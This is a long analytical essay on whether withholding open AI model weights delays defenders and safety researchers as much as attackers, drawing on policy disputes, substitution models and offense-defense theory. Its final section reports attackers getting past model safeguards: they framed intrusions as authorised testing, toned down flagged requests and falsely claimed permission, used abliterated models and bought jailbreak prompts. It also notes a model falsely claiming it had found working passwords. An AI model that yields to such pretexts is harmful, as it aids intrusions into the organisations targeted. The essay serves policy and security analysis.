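# Whether delaying open weights slows defenders and safety researchers as much as attackers

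## What it means to delay open weights, and who objects

A large AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open weights, meaning they publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. These models are usually not fully open source, because the developer doesn't release the training data and training code. Other developers keep the file private and sell access over a network. These hosted models run on the provider's own machines, so the provider can monitor use, refuse requests or withdraw access.

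The most capable models have mostly been closed, with open ones some months behind. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber skills. A capability's closed-only period is the time when only closed models have it. Some governments and developers want that period to be longer for the most dangerous capabilities, so that defenders can prepare. Critics reply with the symmetric-lag objection, which is that defenders and safety researchers need the weights too, so a delay sets them back as much as it does attackers.

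A hospital's four-person security team finds an unfamiliar program on a server that holds patient records, and wants a model to explain what the program does. With a hosted model, an analyst sends the program, and probably some of the surrounding logs, to the provider's machines. The model may answer well, but patient data may have left the hospital, and the provider's filters may block the request because it looks like an attempt to write malware. With open weights, the team can download a model and run it on the hospital's own server. The data stays there, and no provider can block the request or change or retire the model partway through the job. The person who planted the program can download the same model, though. The hospital also has to buy the hardware and supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle, a burden that Microsoft and NVIDIA stress in a joint paper, according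 to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

During the closed-only period the hospital can choose between the hosted model and an older, weaker open one. So can the intruder.

### Why weights arrive late

People use "delay" for three different situations, and policy has a different grip on each.

A developer may release a model before its weights, or without them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) (CAISI is UK AISI's American counterpart). Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

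A law or regulator may hold the weights back instead. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring export licences for the weights of certain large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers models that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Companies already have to register such exports in advance. The Straits Times's *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that foreign customers could still use a covered model through an app or website. On its face, then, the draft would create a closed-only period by law for everyone outside China. That period might be short, because the ministry also promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source AI.

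Some officials in Washington considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Unlike a delay, a ban would leave the files online, so law-abiding security teams would lose access while criminals kept it. That would be worse for defence than a delay that affected both equally.

Often open weights come later without anyone choosing to delay them, because open developers have fewer chips or started later. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs for Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the draft's threshold.

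A developer can delay its own release for as long as it likes, but a longer delay may achieve little because the closed-only period ends when anyone publishes the first comparable open model. If open developer *i* reaches the capability *r*ᵢ months after the closed frontier and then waits *h*ᵢ months to publish, the period's length in months is the smallest value of *r*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ across developers. Suppose one laboratory reaches the capability after five months and waits three, while another reaches it after six and publishes at once. The period lasts six months, so the first laboratory's three-month delay extends it by only one month.

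NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, pointed out in a report on open weights that the risks will persist regardless of American policy if other capable countries do not impose similar restrictions. Chinese companies made the two models that UK AISI picked as candidates for the open-weight lead in cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a Chinese rule could delay open weights more than an American one. But it might speed up releases at first, because the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives laboratories a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final.

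Governments can also slow the followers down, but only indirectly, by restricting sales of advanced chips and acting against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures may lengthen the lag, but they do not let anyone set it at a chosen length, such as nine months, or give anyone a date to plan around.

### The case for holding weights back

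The argument for delay starts from the fact that a developer cannot recall published weights. The provider of a hosted model can respond when it discovers misuse. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it had banned and reported accounts whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic also said it had used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those users had been running a downloaded model, Anthropic could not have detected or stopped them. UK AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

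Safeguards inside the model are a weak replacement for this oversight. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people can undo the current methods for resisting such tampering with "just dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes". CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals somebody has removed. Filtering harmful material out of the training data works better. When UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford did this, the result was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. A developer who filters well might reasonably publish sooner. In cybersecurity,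 though, much of what a filter would remove is knowledge that defenders use to test their own networks.

Delay also gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "a window for cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems" to act before others get the same capability without the safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written from a self-described neutral position, makes a similar argument about dangerous AI in general: if the closed systems are trustworthy, their lead of about six months is time to issue warnings and plan.

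Together, these points suggest that publishing too early is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can't recall published weights. This is a good reason to wait a little when in doubt, but it doesn't establish how long to wait, and the argument depends on somebody using the extra time. The phrase "with access" in UK AISI's description matters because the hospital may not have access.

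UK AISI researchers call open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", and some of the institute's own safety research requires access to weights. They list several tools, including staged release and, for high-risk systems, no open release at all, but UK AISI does not conclude that weights should stay closed.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers hosted by Nvidia and Microsoft. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese laboratories. The letter had 25 signatories at launch and 77 a few days later, which is why many press accounts say "more than 70 companies". Microsoft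 counted more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined later.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They also argue that open models help safety research because a broad community can examine their behaviour and develop safeguards, whereas outsiders cannot see some of the ways closed models fail.

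The letter has two gaps as an argument against delay. The signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and a wait of some months is not obviously either. Needing comparable capabilities also doesn't mean needing the weights, since a hosted model has the capabilities too. The letter supports the symmetric-lag objection only if hosted access fails many defenders, because providers refuse them, the law forbids it, or their work requires looking inside the model.

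Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the threat, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not ask for a fixed delay, but testing takes time and a model that failed would presumably stay unpublished, so his proposal could produce a regulatory delay.

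Amodei disagreed with the letter about who benefits. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, for example, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. His example concerns future models and does not rest on measurements, and he said that testing should settle such questions. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, was less careful, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews reported in November in *Open models promise cheaper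 AI. But can they keep it secure?*

Commercial interests don't show who is right, because companies on both sides have them. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but denied that this was ever his goal.

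### The objection from practitioners

Hugging Face had made a more specific case for open models in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber skills that it gave only to selected organisations. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the class of capability that attackers can already find. It also makes one of the points missing from the July letter, that organisations with sensitive data should generally not send it through an outside provider, and can inspect, adapt and run an open model behind their own firewall. That summer, Hugging Face itself used open models to investigate an intrusion after hosted models had blocked the work.

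However, part of the post weakens the objection. Hugging Face holds that the results came from the whole system around Mythos, including computing power, speed and software for probing code, and that smaller models inside expert-built systems could perhaps do similar work more cheaply. If so, defenders lose less when the best weights are delayed, because they can build on the weights they already have, though attackers could do the same.

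Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in corporate security, objects in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* to locked-down models and heavy guardrails in general, not only to restrictions on weights. He says defenders were losing before AI arrived. The testers his employers hired to break in succeeded alarmingly often, and security teams never have time for more than the most obvious risks. He argues that if attackers had been held back by a shortage of unknown software flaws, AI should have set off a flood of breaches by now, and he sees none. He thinks AI offers labour, perhaps a hundred software agents for each human engineer. Making that labour dependable for defence will take experiments by thousands of company teams, hobbyists and academics, who need access to the models. He adds that people raised the same fears about encryption in the 1990s and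 about Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into systems, and that openness turned out to be the right choice each time.

Saxe's best evidence is that there has been no flood of attacks, but that evidence only runs up to the time he wrote. Ding and Anderson reported in November that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Those attacks do not amount to a flood, but Saxe would have to watch for cases like them, and he says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it. If attackers can already get in whenever they choose, as Saxe describes, then releasing weights early or withholding them makes little difference to their power.

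### Three claims in one objection

"Defenders" covers people with little in common. They include large banks that have accounts with hosted providers and may get new models early, hospitals with small teams and old machines, and volunteers who maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Some institutions must keep their data under their own country's control (data sovereignty) or run networks with no connection to the internet (air-gapped). Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, need to read and change its weights and internal activations (white-box access). Biosecurity groups want models for detecting and countering disease. Among attackers, a sophisticated one, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, can look for another model or route that gives a comparable capability (a substitute). Opportunistic attackers act only when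 a tool is cheap and easy to get, so a delay probably affects them most.

With these groups in view, the symmetric-lag objection separates into three claims:

- **Equal time.** Withholding weights for six months sets defenders and attackers back by the same six months. This fails for a bank that already uses the closed model, and it fails the other way for a state agency with a good substitute.
- **Equal usefulness lost.** Two people can wait equally long and lose very different things. An interpretability researcher may get almost nothing from a hosted model that returns only text, while a fraudster who wants more convincing emails can probably manage with last year's open model.
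- **No net gain for defence.** Once everyone has done what they can with the months, defenders are no better placed than they would have been without the delay.

The claim about net gain does not follow from the other two. Even if a six-month delay slowed a hospital as much as its attackers, the hospital could come out ahead by spending that time installing updates and testing its backups. This work needs no advanced model, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been urging organisations to get such basics in order. Suppose instead that the delay slows only the attackers, but the maker of the hospital's scanners takes nine months to fix a flaw that a closed model found in the first week. The weights come out in month six, so for the next three months the hospital is as exposed as it would have been without a delay.

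## Measuring whose access a delay postpones

A delay slows an actor only if that actor can't get the capability some other way. While a developer withholds weights, an intruder targeting a hospital might steal them, train a copy on the closed model's outputs, rent access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign laboratory to publish something similar. The hospital's own team has fewer ways to get the capability, though it may have an account for the hosted model that the intruder lacks. Measuring whom a delay slows, and by how much, requires comparing each actor's access to the capability with and without the release.

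*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) supplied the usual vocabulary for this comparison. It defines the marginal risk of an open model as the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. To assess that risk, an analyst names a threat and an attacker, describes existing risks and defences, looks for evidence that open models make matters worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor's team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by international experts, reported a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare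 a model with what is already available.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks and leaves out the downsides of *not* releasing a model. The symmetric-lag objection concerns those downsides. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) tries to model the objection mathematically for each actor.

### The wait for a substitute

In Commey's model, a laboratory has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for an adequate substitute, and each finds one at a random time. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the job, because a system that can find software flaws may still be unable to carry out an intrusion or reconstruct one afterwards.

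The model assigns each actor a constant yearly rate, λ (lambda), of getting a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ, so a rate of 0.7 means a wait of about 1.4 years. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Rates from independent routes add up, so an actor with a rate of 0.2 for theft and 0.5 for a rival's release has a combined rate of 0.7. Because the rate is constant, an attacker who has searched for a year without success has the same expected wait as one who has just started.

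To compare the two sides over time, Commey adds up the years in which each has the capability and gives later years less weight. A discount rate, ρ (rho), sets how fast the weight falls. An actor who gets the capability at time *T* and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. Averaging over all the possible values of *T* gives the actor's discounted access:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

An actor with a higher rate λ always has higher access A. So withholding leaves sophisticated attackers with more access than defenders exactly when the attackers' rate is higher, a result Commey calls access inversion. Attackers might well have the higher rate, because they may want the capability more or be better at getting round controls.

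In the paper's illustrative baseline, attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, and the discount rate ρ is 0.35. Discounted access is then about 2.09 years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders. Immediate release would give both sides the maximum of 1/ρ, or 2.86 years, so withholding reduces discounted access by 0.77 years for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Defenders lose more on average, but they still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

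All of this assumes that the laboratory withholds the weights for good. If it publishes them after a fixed delay, an actor gets the capability either on the release date or on finding a substitute, whichever comes first. The average postponement for a delay of τ years is then (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ, without discounting. For the baseline rates, and for an opportunistic attacker who has no substitute at all, this gives:

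| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Attackers with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Average wait if the weights never come out | 12.6 months | 17.1 months | unlimited |
| Average postponement from a six-month delay | 4.8 months | 5.1 months | 6 months |
| Average postponement from a two-year delay | 10.7 months | 12.9 months | 24 months |

At these rates, a six-month delay holds up attackers and defenders for nearly the same time. Attackers find substitutes about a third faster, but neither group finds many in six months, so defenders lose only about nine days more. The difference is large only if the delay is long or the attacker finds substitutes much faster. An attacker who finds substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, and so waits three months on average, would lose only 2.6 months to the six-month delay, and one who already has a substitute would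 lose nothing.

Commey assumes that the two sides find substitutes independently, which can't be quite right, because a foreign laboratory that publishes comparable weights gives them to everyone on the same day. This doesn't change the access figures, since each depends only on that actor's own rate. A shared route brings the two rates closer together. Assuming constant rates is a bigger simplification. If comparable open models tend to arrive about half a year after closed ones, the chance of a substitute is low at first and then jumps. A three-month delay would then make nearly everyone who relies on open models wait the full three months.

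### What release adds, and to whom

Policymakers often want to know something more specific, which is who would be more capable a year from now if the weights came out today. Let *q* be the usefulness of the capability to an actor. Release gives the actor *q* for certain, while without release the actor has it only with the probability of having found a substitute by then. The gain from release at date *t* is therefore

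ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

If the capability is equally useful to both sides, release adds more to whichever side finds substitutes more slowly. The formal case against withholding rests on this point. In the baseline, the capability is somewhat more useful for attack (1.10) than for defence (0.95), but at one year release still adds slightly more to defenders (about 0.47) than to attackers (about 0.43).

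This lead depends on the date. At six months, the same formula gives 0.68 for attackers and 0.67 for defenders, and the two figures are equal at about seven months. By two years they are 0.16 and 0.23. Early on, few people on either side have found a substitute, so the greater usefulness for attack has the larger effect. Later, most attackers would have had the capability anyway. The baseline therefore supports an argument against withholding weights only after about seven months.

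Suppose the lag is exactly symmetric, with both sides at a rate of 0.70 and the capability equally useful to both (*q* = 1). Withholding leaves each side with 1.90 discounted years of access, and release adds 0.50 to each at one year. Both sides therefore lose equal time and equal usefulness by assumption, and the remaining claim to test is that defence gains nothing. In Commey's simplest version, a unit of attacker capability adds α to harm and a unit of defender capability removes β. If α equals β and broad participation brings no extra defensive benefit, the two effects of release cancel, and the choice depends on other factors, such as misuse by opportunists and the general benefits of open models. If α is larger than β, withholding reduces harm even though it slows both sides equally.

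Places like hospitals may have a larger α. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, while attackers face no such constraint.

Commey also gives cases that go against the objection:

- **Defenders find substitutes faster.** If attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release adds 0.82 to attackers at one year and 0.22 to defenders, about 3.7 times as much.
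- **The capability is far more useful for attack.** Attackers with a rate of 2 get substitutes four times as fast as defenders with a rate of 0.5. But if the capability is five times as useful to attackers, release still adds more to them, 0.68 against 0.61.
- **Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes.** With a rate near zero, release gives them nearly the whole value of the capability at any date, so they are also the people whom a delay holds back most.

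*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which asks when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, had already described the third group in words. Two of its main factors are counterfactual possession, meaning whether an actor would get the knowledge anyway, and whether the actor could absorb and apply it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. Where the zone lies depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that were close to finding it themselves, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, because those attackers are the hardest to slow down and many others have less talent and computing power.

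Shevlane and Dafoe's paper differs from Commey's on how to treat other developers' releases. Researchers often say that publishing does little harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should not count, and that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey's substitution rates include rival and foreign releases as routes to a substitute. That approach suits a single laboratory, which has to treat other developers' releases as given. Shevlane and Dafoe's suits a government whose rule covers most of the leading open developers, as China's draft export licence might. Such a government partly chooses the substitution rate itself, so it can't cite that rate as a reason why restriction is useless.

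### Giving both sides the same tool

Even when both sides gain the same capability on the same day, the effect depends on how much they had before. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked this out for software flaws. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws that nobody knows about. An attacker finds *A* of them at random and a defender finds *D*, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that only it has found, known as zero-days. The expected number of zero-days is

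A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker ends up with 1.6 zero-days on average. That rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones fill it.

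So giving everyone a better flaw-finding model at once could help either side. If both go from finding two flaws to finding four, the attacker gains, but if both go from six to eight, the defender gains. Organisations with weak security are probably at the low end. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on "trailing-edge" organisations, starts from the finding that more flaws are available than attackers have the capacity to exploit.

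Unequal access matters more than either of these shifts. If a delay keeps the attacker at two while defenders with hosted access reach eight, the attacker is left with 0.4 zero-days. If the attacker finds a substitute and reaches eight while the hospital's software supplier stays at two, the attacker is left with 6.4. A delay can produce either result, and the second is much worse than giving the model to both. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports a similar effect from a different model. In an illustrative run, AI made the attackers four times faster and left the defence unchanged, and the expected attack surface grew substantially.

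Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out new flaws, treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it, and assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders, and they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. This matters for open weights because attackers and defenders who run the same published model could be especially likely to find the same flaws.

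Whether release helps defenders also depends on the kind of weakness involved. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would often do more harm than good for security, mainly because much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, which they say is why disclosing them often helps defence. A model that mostly finds software flaws is therefore a better candidate for release than their general conclusion suggests. They are more pessimistic about pathogens, because some viruses have no vaccine.

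### When release overtakes control

Commey uses the simple version of the model to ask how quickly attackers would have to find substitutes before immediate release became the better policy. Let Ψ (psi) be the social value of release minus the value of controlled access, meaning a hosted or gated model. When attackers never find a substitute, Ψ has some starting value, Ψ(0). As their rate λ_S rises, controlled access prevents less and less of the harm they can do, and Ψ goes up:

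Ψ(λ_S) = Ψ(0) + (αq_S/ρ) × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ)

Here q_S is the capability's usefulness to attackers, and αq_S/ρ is all the discounted harm that they would do if they had it from the first day. Suppose that release starts out behind, and let θ (theta) be the size of its deficit as a share of that harm. Release catches up when the attackers' rate reaches

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

At the baseline discount rate, the threshold is 0.53 a year for a deficit of 60%, or an average wait of nearly two years. For a deficit of 90%, it is 3.15 a year, or an average wait of under four months. At a 90% deficit, attackers have to be very fast before release is worthwhile, because withholding still prevents a good deal of harm in the meantime.

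There may be no threshold. If the deficit is 100% or more, because opportunistic misuse is severe or because weights that nobody can recall do a lot of damage, controlled access is better no matter how fast sophisticated attackers are. If the general benefits of release are large enough, release is better even if those attackers could never find a substitute.

The threshold falls when many independent defenders contribute work that a central team could not, such as checking unusual software or writing fixes in languages that few people use. This holds if release increases the number of active defenders enough to outweigh what they lose to built-in safeguards. The baseline easily meets this condition, but only because it assumes controlled access reaches 18% of the defenders whom open weights would reach.

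If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the weights does not deny it that capability. Defenders still lose the use of the model, so withholding is justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough permanent damage, to make up for that loss.

### Comparing four release policies

The fuller version of the model compares controlled access with three kinds of release. In the first, selected defenders get the AI model before everyone else. In the other two, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Harm now grows more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but in the baseline the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Also in the baseline, they reduce the capability's value to defenders by 13%.

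The policy with the best baseline score is the defender-first window, with a length of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the model allows a maximum of two years and the answer is close to that limit. Working each score back into its parts with the paper's formulas gives the following, in the model's own units:

| Policy | General benefits | Harm | One-off losses and delay costs | Total |
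|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Defenders first, then release | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

Harm is almost the same under controlled access and under open weights with safeguards. Release cuts the harm from sophisticated attackers from 1.62 to 1.03, mostly because the baseline gives great weight to the work of many independent defenders. But it raises opportunistic misuse from 0.07 to 0.67, which cancels the gain. On these numbers, open weights with safeguards come out ahead because of the first column, which covers general benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, rather than a net gain for defence. If all four policies had the same general benefits as controlled access, controlled access would come first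 at −1.46, ahead of the best defender-first window at −1.57 and open weights with safeguards at −1.85.

The 62% figure for safeguards may also be generous, because an opportunist can simply download an "abliterated" copy once somebody has uploaded one.

Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs at once, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the chosen ranges. With narrower ranges, controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones it came first in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. In 6.9% of the original combinations, the best policy beat the next by less than 0.01.

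In Commey's model, opportunistic misuse by low-skilled attackers had the largest effect on the ranking. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when this misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% between the lowest and highest quarters for the general benefits of release, and from 25.3% to 12.9% for attackers' speed relative to defenders. The symmetric-lag objection is about this relative speed, which changed the ranking less than either of the other two inputs.

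The scans also assume that more open policies always bring greater general benefits, which Commey calls the most consequential structural assumption in the model. The model also treats all defenders as one population, so the bank with a hosted account and the hospital without one share a single rate.

### The numbers nobody has

Commey chose every parameter for illustration and estimated none of them from data. The conclusions about access follow from the assumptions, but the attackers' rate of 0.95 and the defenders' 0.70 are not findings, and nothing in the paper shows that real attackers are faster. The paper lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured:

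1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how much time and money different kinds of defender need to get one that they can legally use;
3. how long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested protection that is actually running;
4. how many attackers act only because public weights make it easy, and how much harm they do;
5. how much extra defensive work broad participation produces, and what it costs to turn a capability into protection rather than attack;
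6. how often hosted providers block legitimate security work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive data from an incident can stay on the defender's own systems.

Landolt and colleagues had a similar problem in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). Public data could not supply the delay costs for their model of early release to defenders, so they tried a range of values.

Some of these gaps will be hard to fill. Estimating the first requires specifying the attacker, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers usually do this implicitly or inconsistently. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, prior knowledge, money and time. A skilled group with two years to work will have a very different substitution rate from a lone fraudster with a week, so an evaluation that doesn't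 specify the attacker can't inform either estimate.

In early 2024, Kapoor's team judged that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding, partly because they knew of no successful attack that had used one. The models of the time were much weaker than today's. The judgment also depended on an unmeasured assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, including those built on open models. A long delay could undermine that advantage for defenders who depend on open weights, while a short one might protect it for those who already have hosted access.

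Developers can at least compare capabilities before they publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tested the open-weight model gpt-oss against existing systems, including the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to find out what its release would add to the capabilities malicious users already had. This kind of test shows whether a substitute exists on the day of release, but not how long a particular group would take to find it, pay for the hardware and get it working. Commey makes the same point about UK AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag.

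## How attackers get comparable models while weights are withheld

Nobody has measured how fast attackers find substitutes, but laboratories, security companies and governments have documented several of the routes. An attacker might steal or copy a model, rent access to one, misuse an account for the hosted model, work for a state that builds its own, or get better results from an older open model. The cost of these routes ranges from a credit card purchase to a government's budget.

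The routes open to attackers also depend on how the developer withholds the weights. Anyone can open an account for a hosted model on general sale, but an attacker could not simply sign up for Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April.

### Accounts on hosted models

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Two months earlier, its staff had noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group they judged with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used the agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions in each intrusion. The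 attackers had deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Outsiders can't easily check these figures, because only Anthropic saw the sessions. Still, a state-backed group used Claude even though Anthropic had never published the model's weights. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites the campaign as an example of one person managing a team of hacking agents. Because the group used a hosted model, Anthropic was able to map the operation over about ten days, ban the accounts as it found them and warn the organisations affected.

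In June 2026 the research group OALABS described a man who had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarises what OALABS found in a copy of his working files. His instructions were vague and showed little skill, and he was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked server. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he toned the request down, insisted that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

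Uren points out that a criminal's request can look the same as a hired tester's, so a provider can't tell them apart without knowing who is asking and why. He thinks the man could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own machine. In Commey's model, opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, but this one didn't need a substitute because he could buy the capability he wanted. Withholding the model's weights would hardly have slowed him while anyone could rent it, though restricting it to vetted users might have.

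In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren takes this as an acknowledgement that governments can no longer keep such capabilities from criminals.

### Bought access and stolen weights

Criminals who don't want to use their own accounts can buy access from others. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, hackers buy stolen keys to hosted models, prompts for getting around safeguards, and language models that other criminals have built for attacks. This route suits people with some money and little skill. Requests made with a stolen key still go to the provider's machines, though, and the key stops working once the provider or the owner notices.

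An attacker who stole the weights would be beyond the provider's control. State agencies are the most likely to manage this, but there is little public evidence of such theft. Anthropic and OALABS both described misused accounts, and the trade Axios reported is in keys, not model files. A thief would also need hardware to run the model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the week Anthropic announced Mythos, guessed that a model with eight trillion parameters would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $10,000 a day. The newsletter warned readers not to treat its estimates as fact. If the guess is roughly right, a state or a rich criminal group could run a stolen model of that size, but most other attackers couldn't.

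### Copying a model or building one

Distillation is mainly an option for developers, because it requires a great many of the stronger model's answers and enough computing power to train on them. Ordinary criminals benefit only when a developer publishes the resulting model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the claim remains unproven.

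Distillation probably doesn't fully explain Chinese models' cyber skills. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test in which GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, outperformed Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws in ten private scenarios, one of them based on an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have looked up the answers. A model that had only learned to imitate Opus should have done worse than Opus on these problems.

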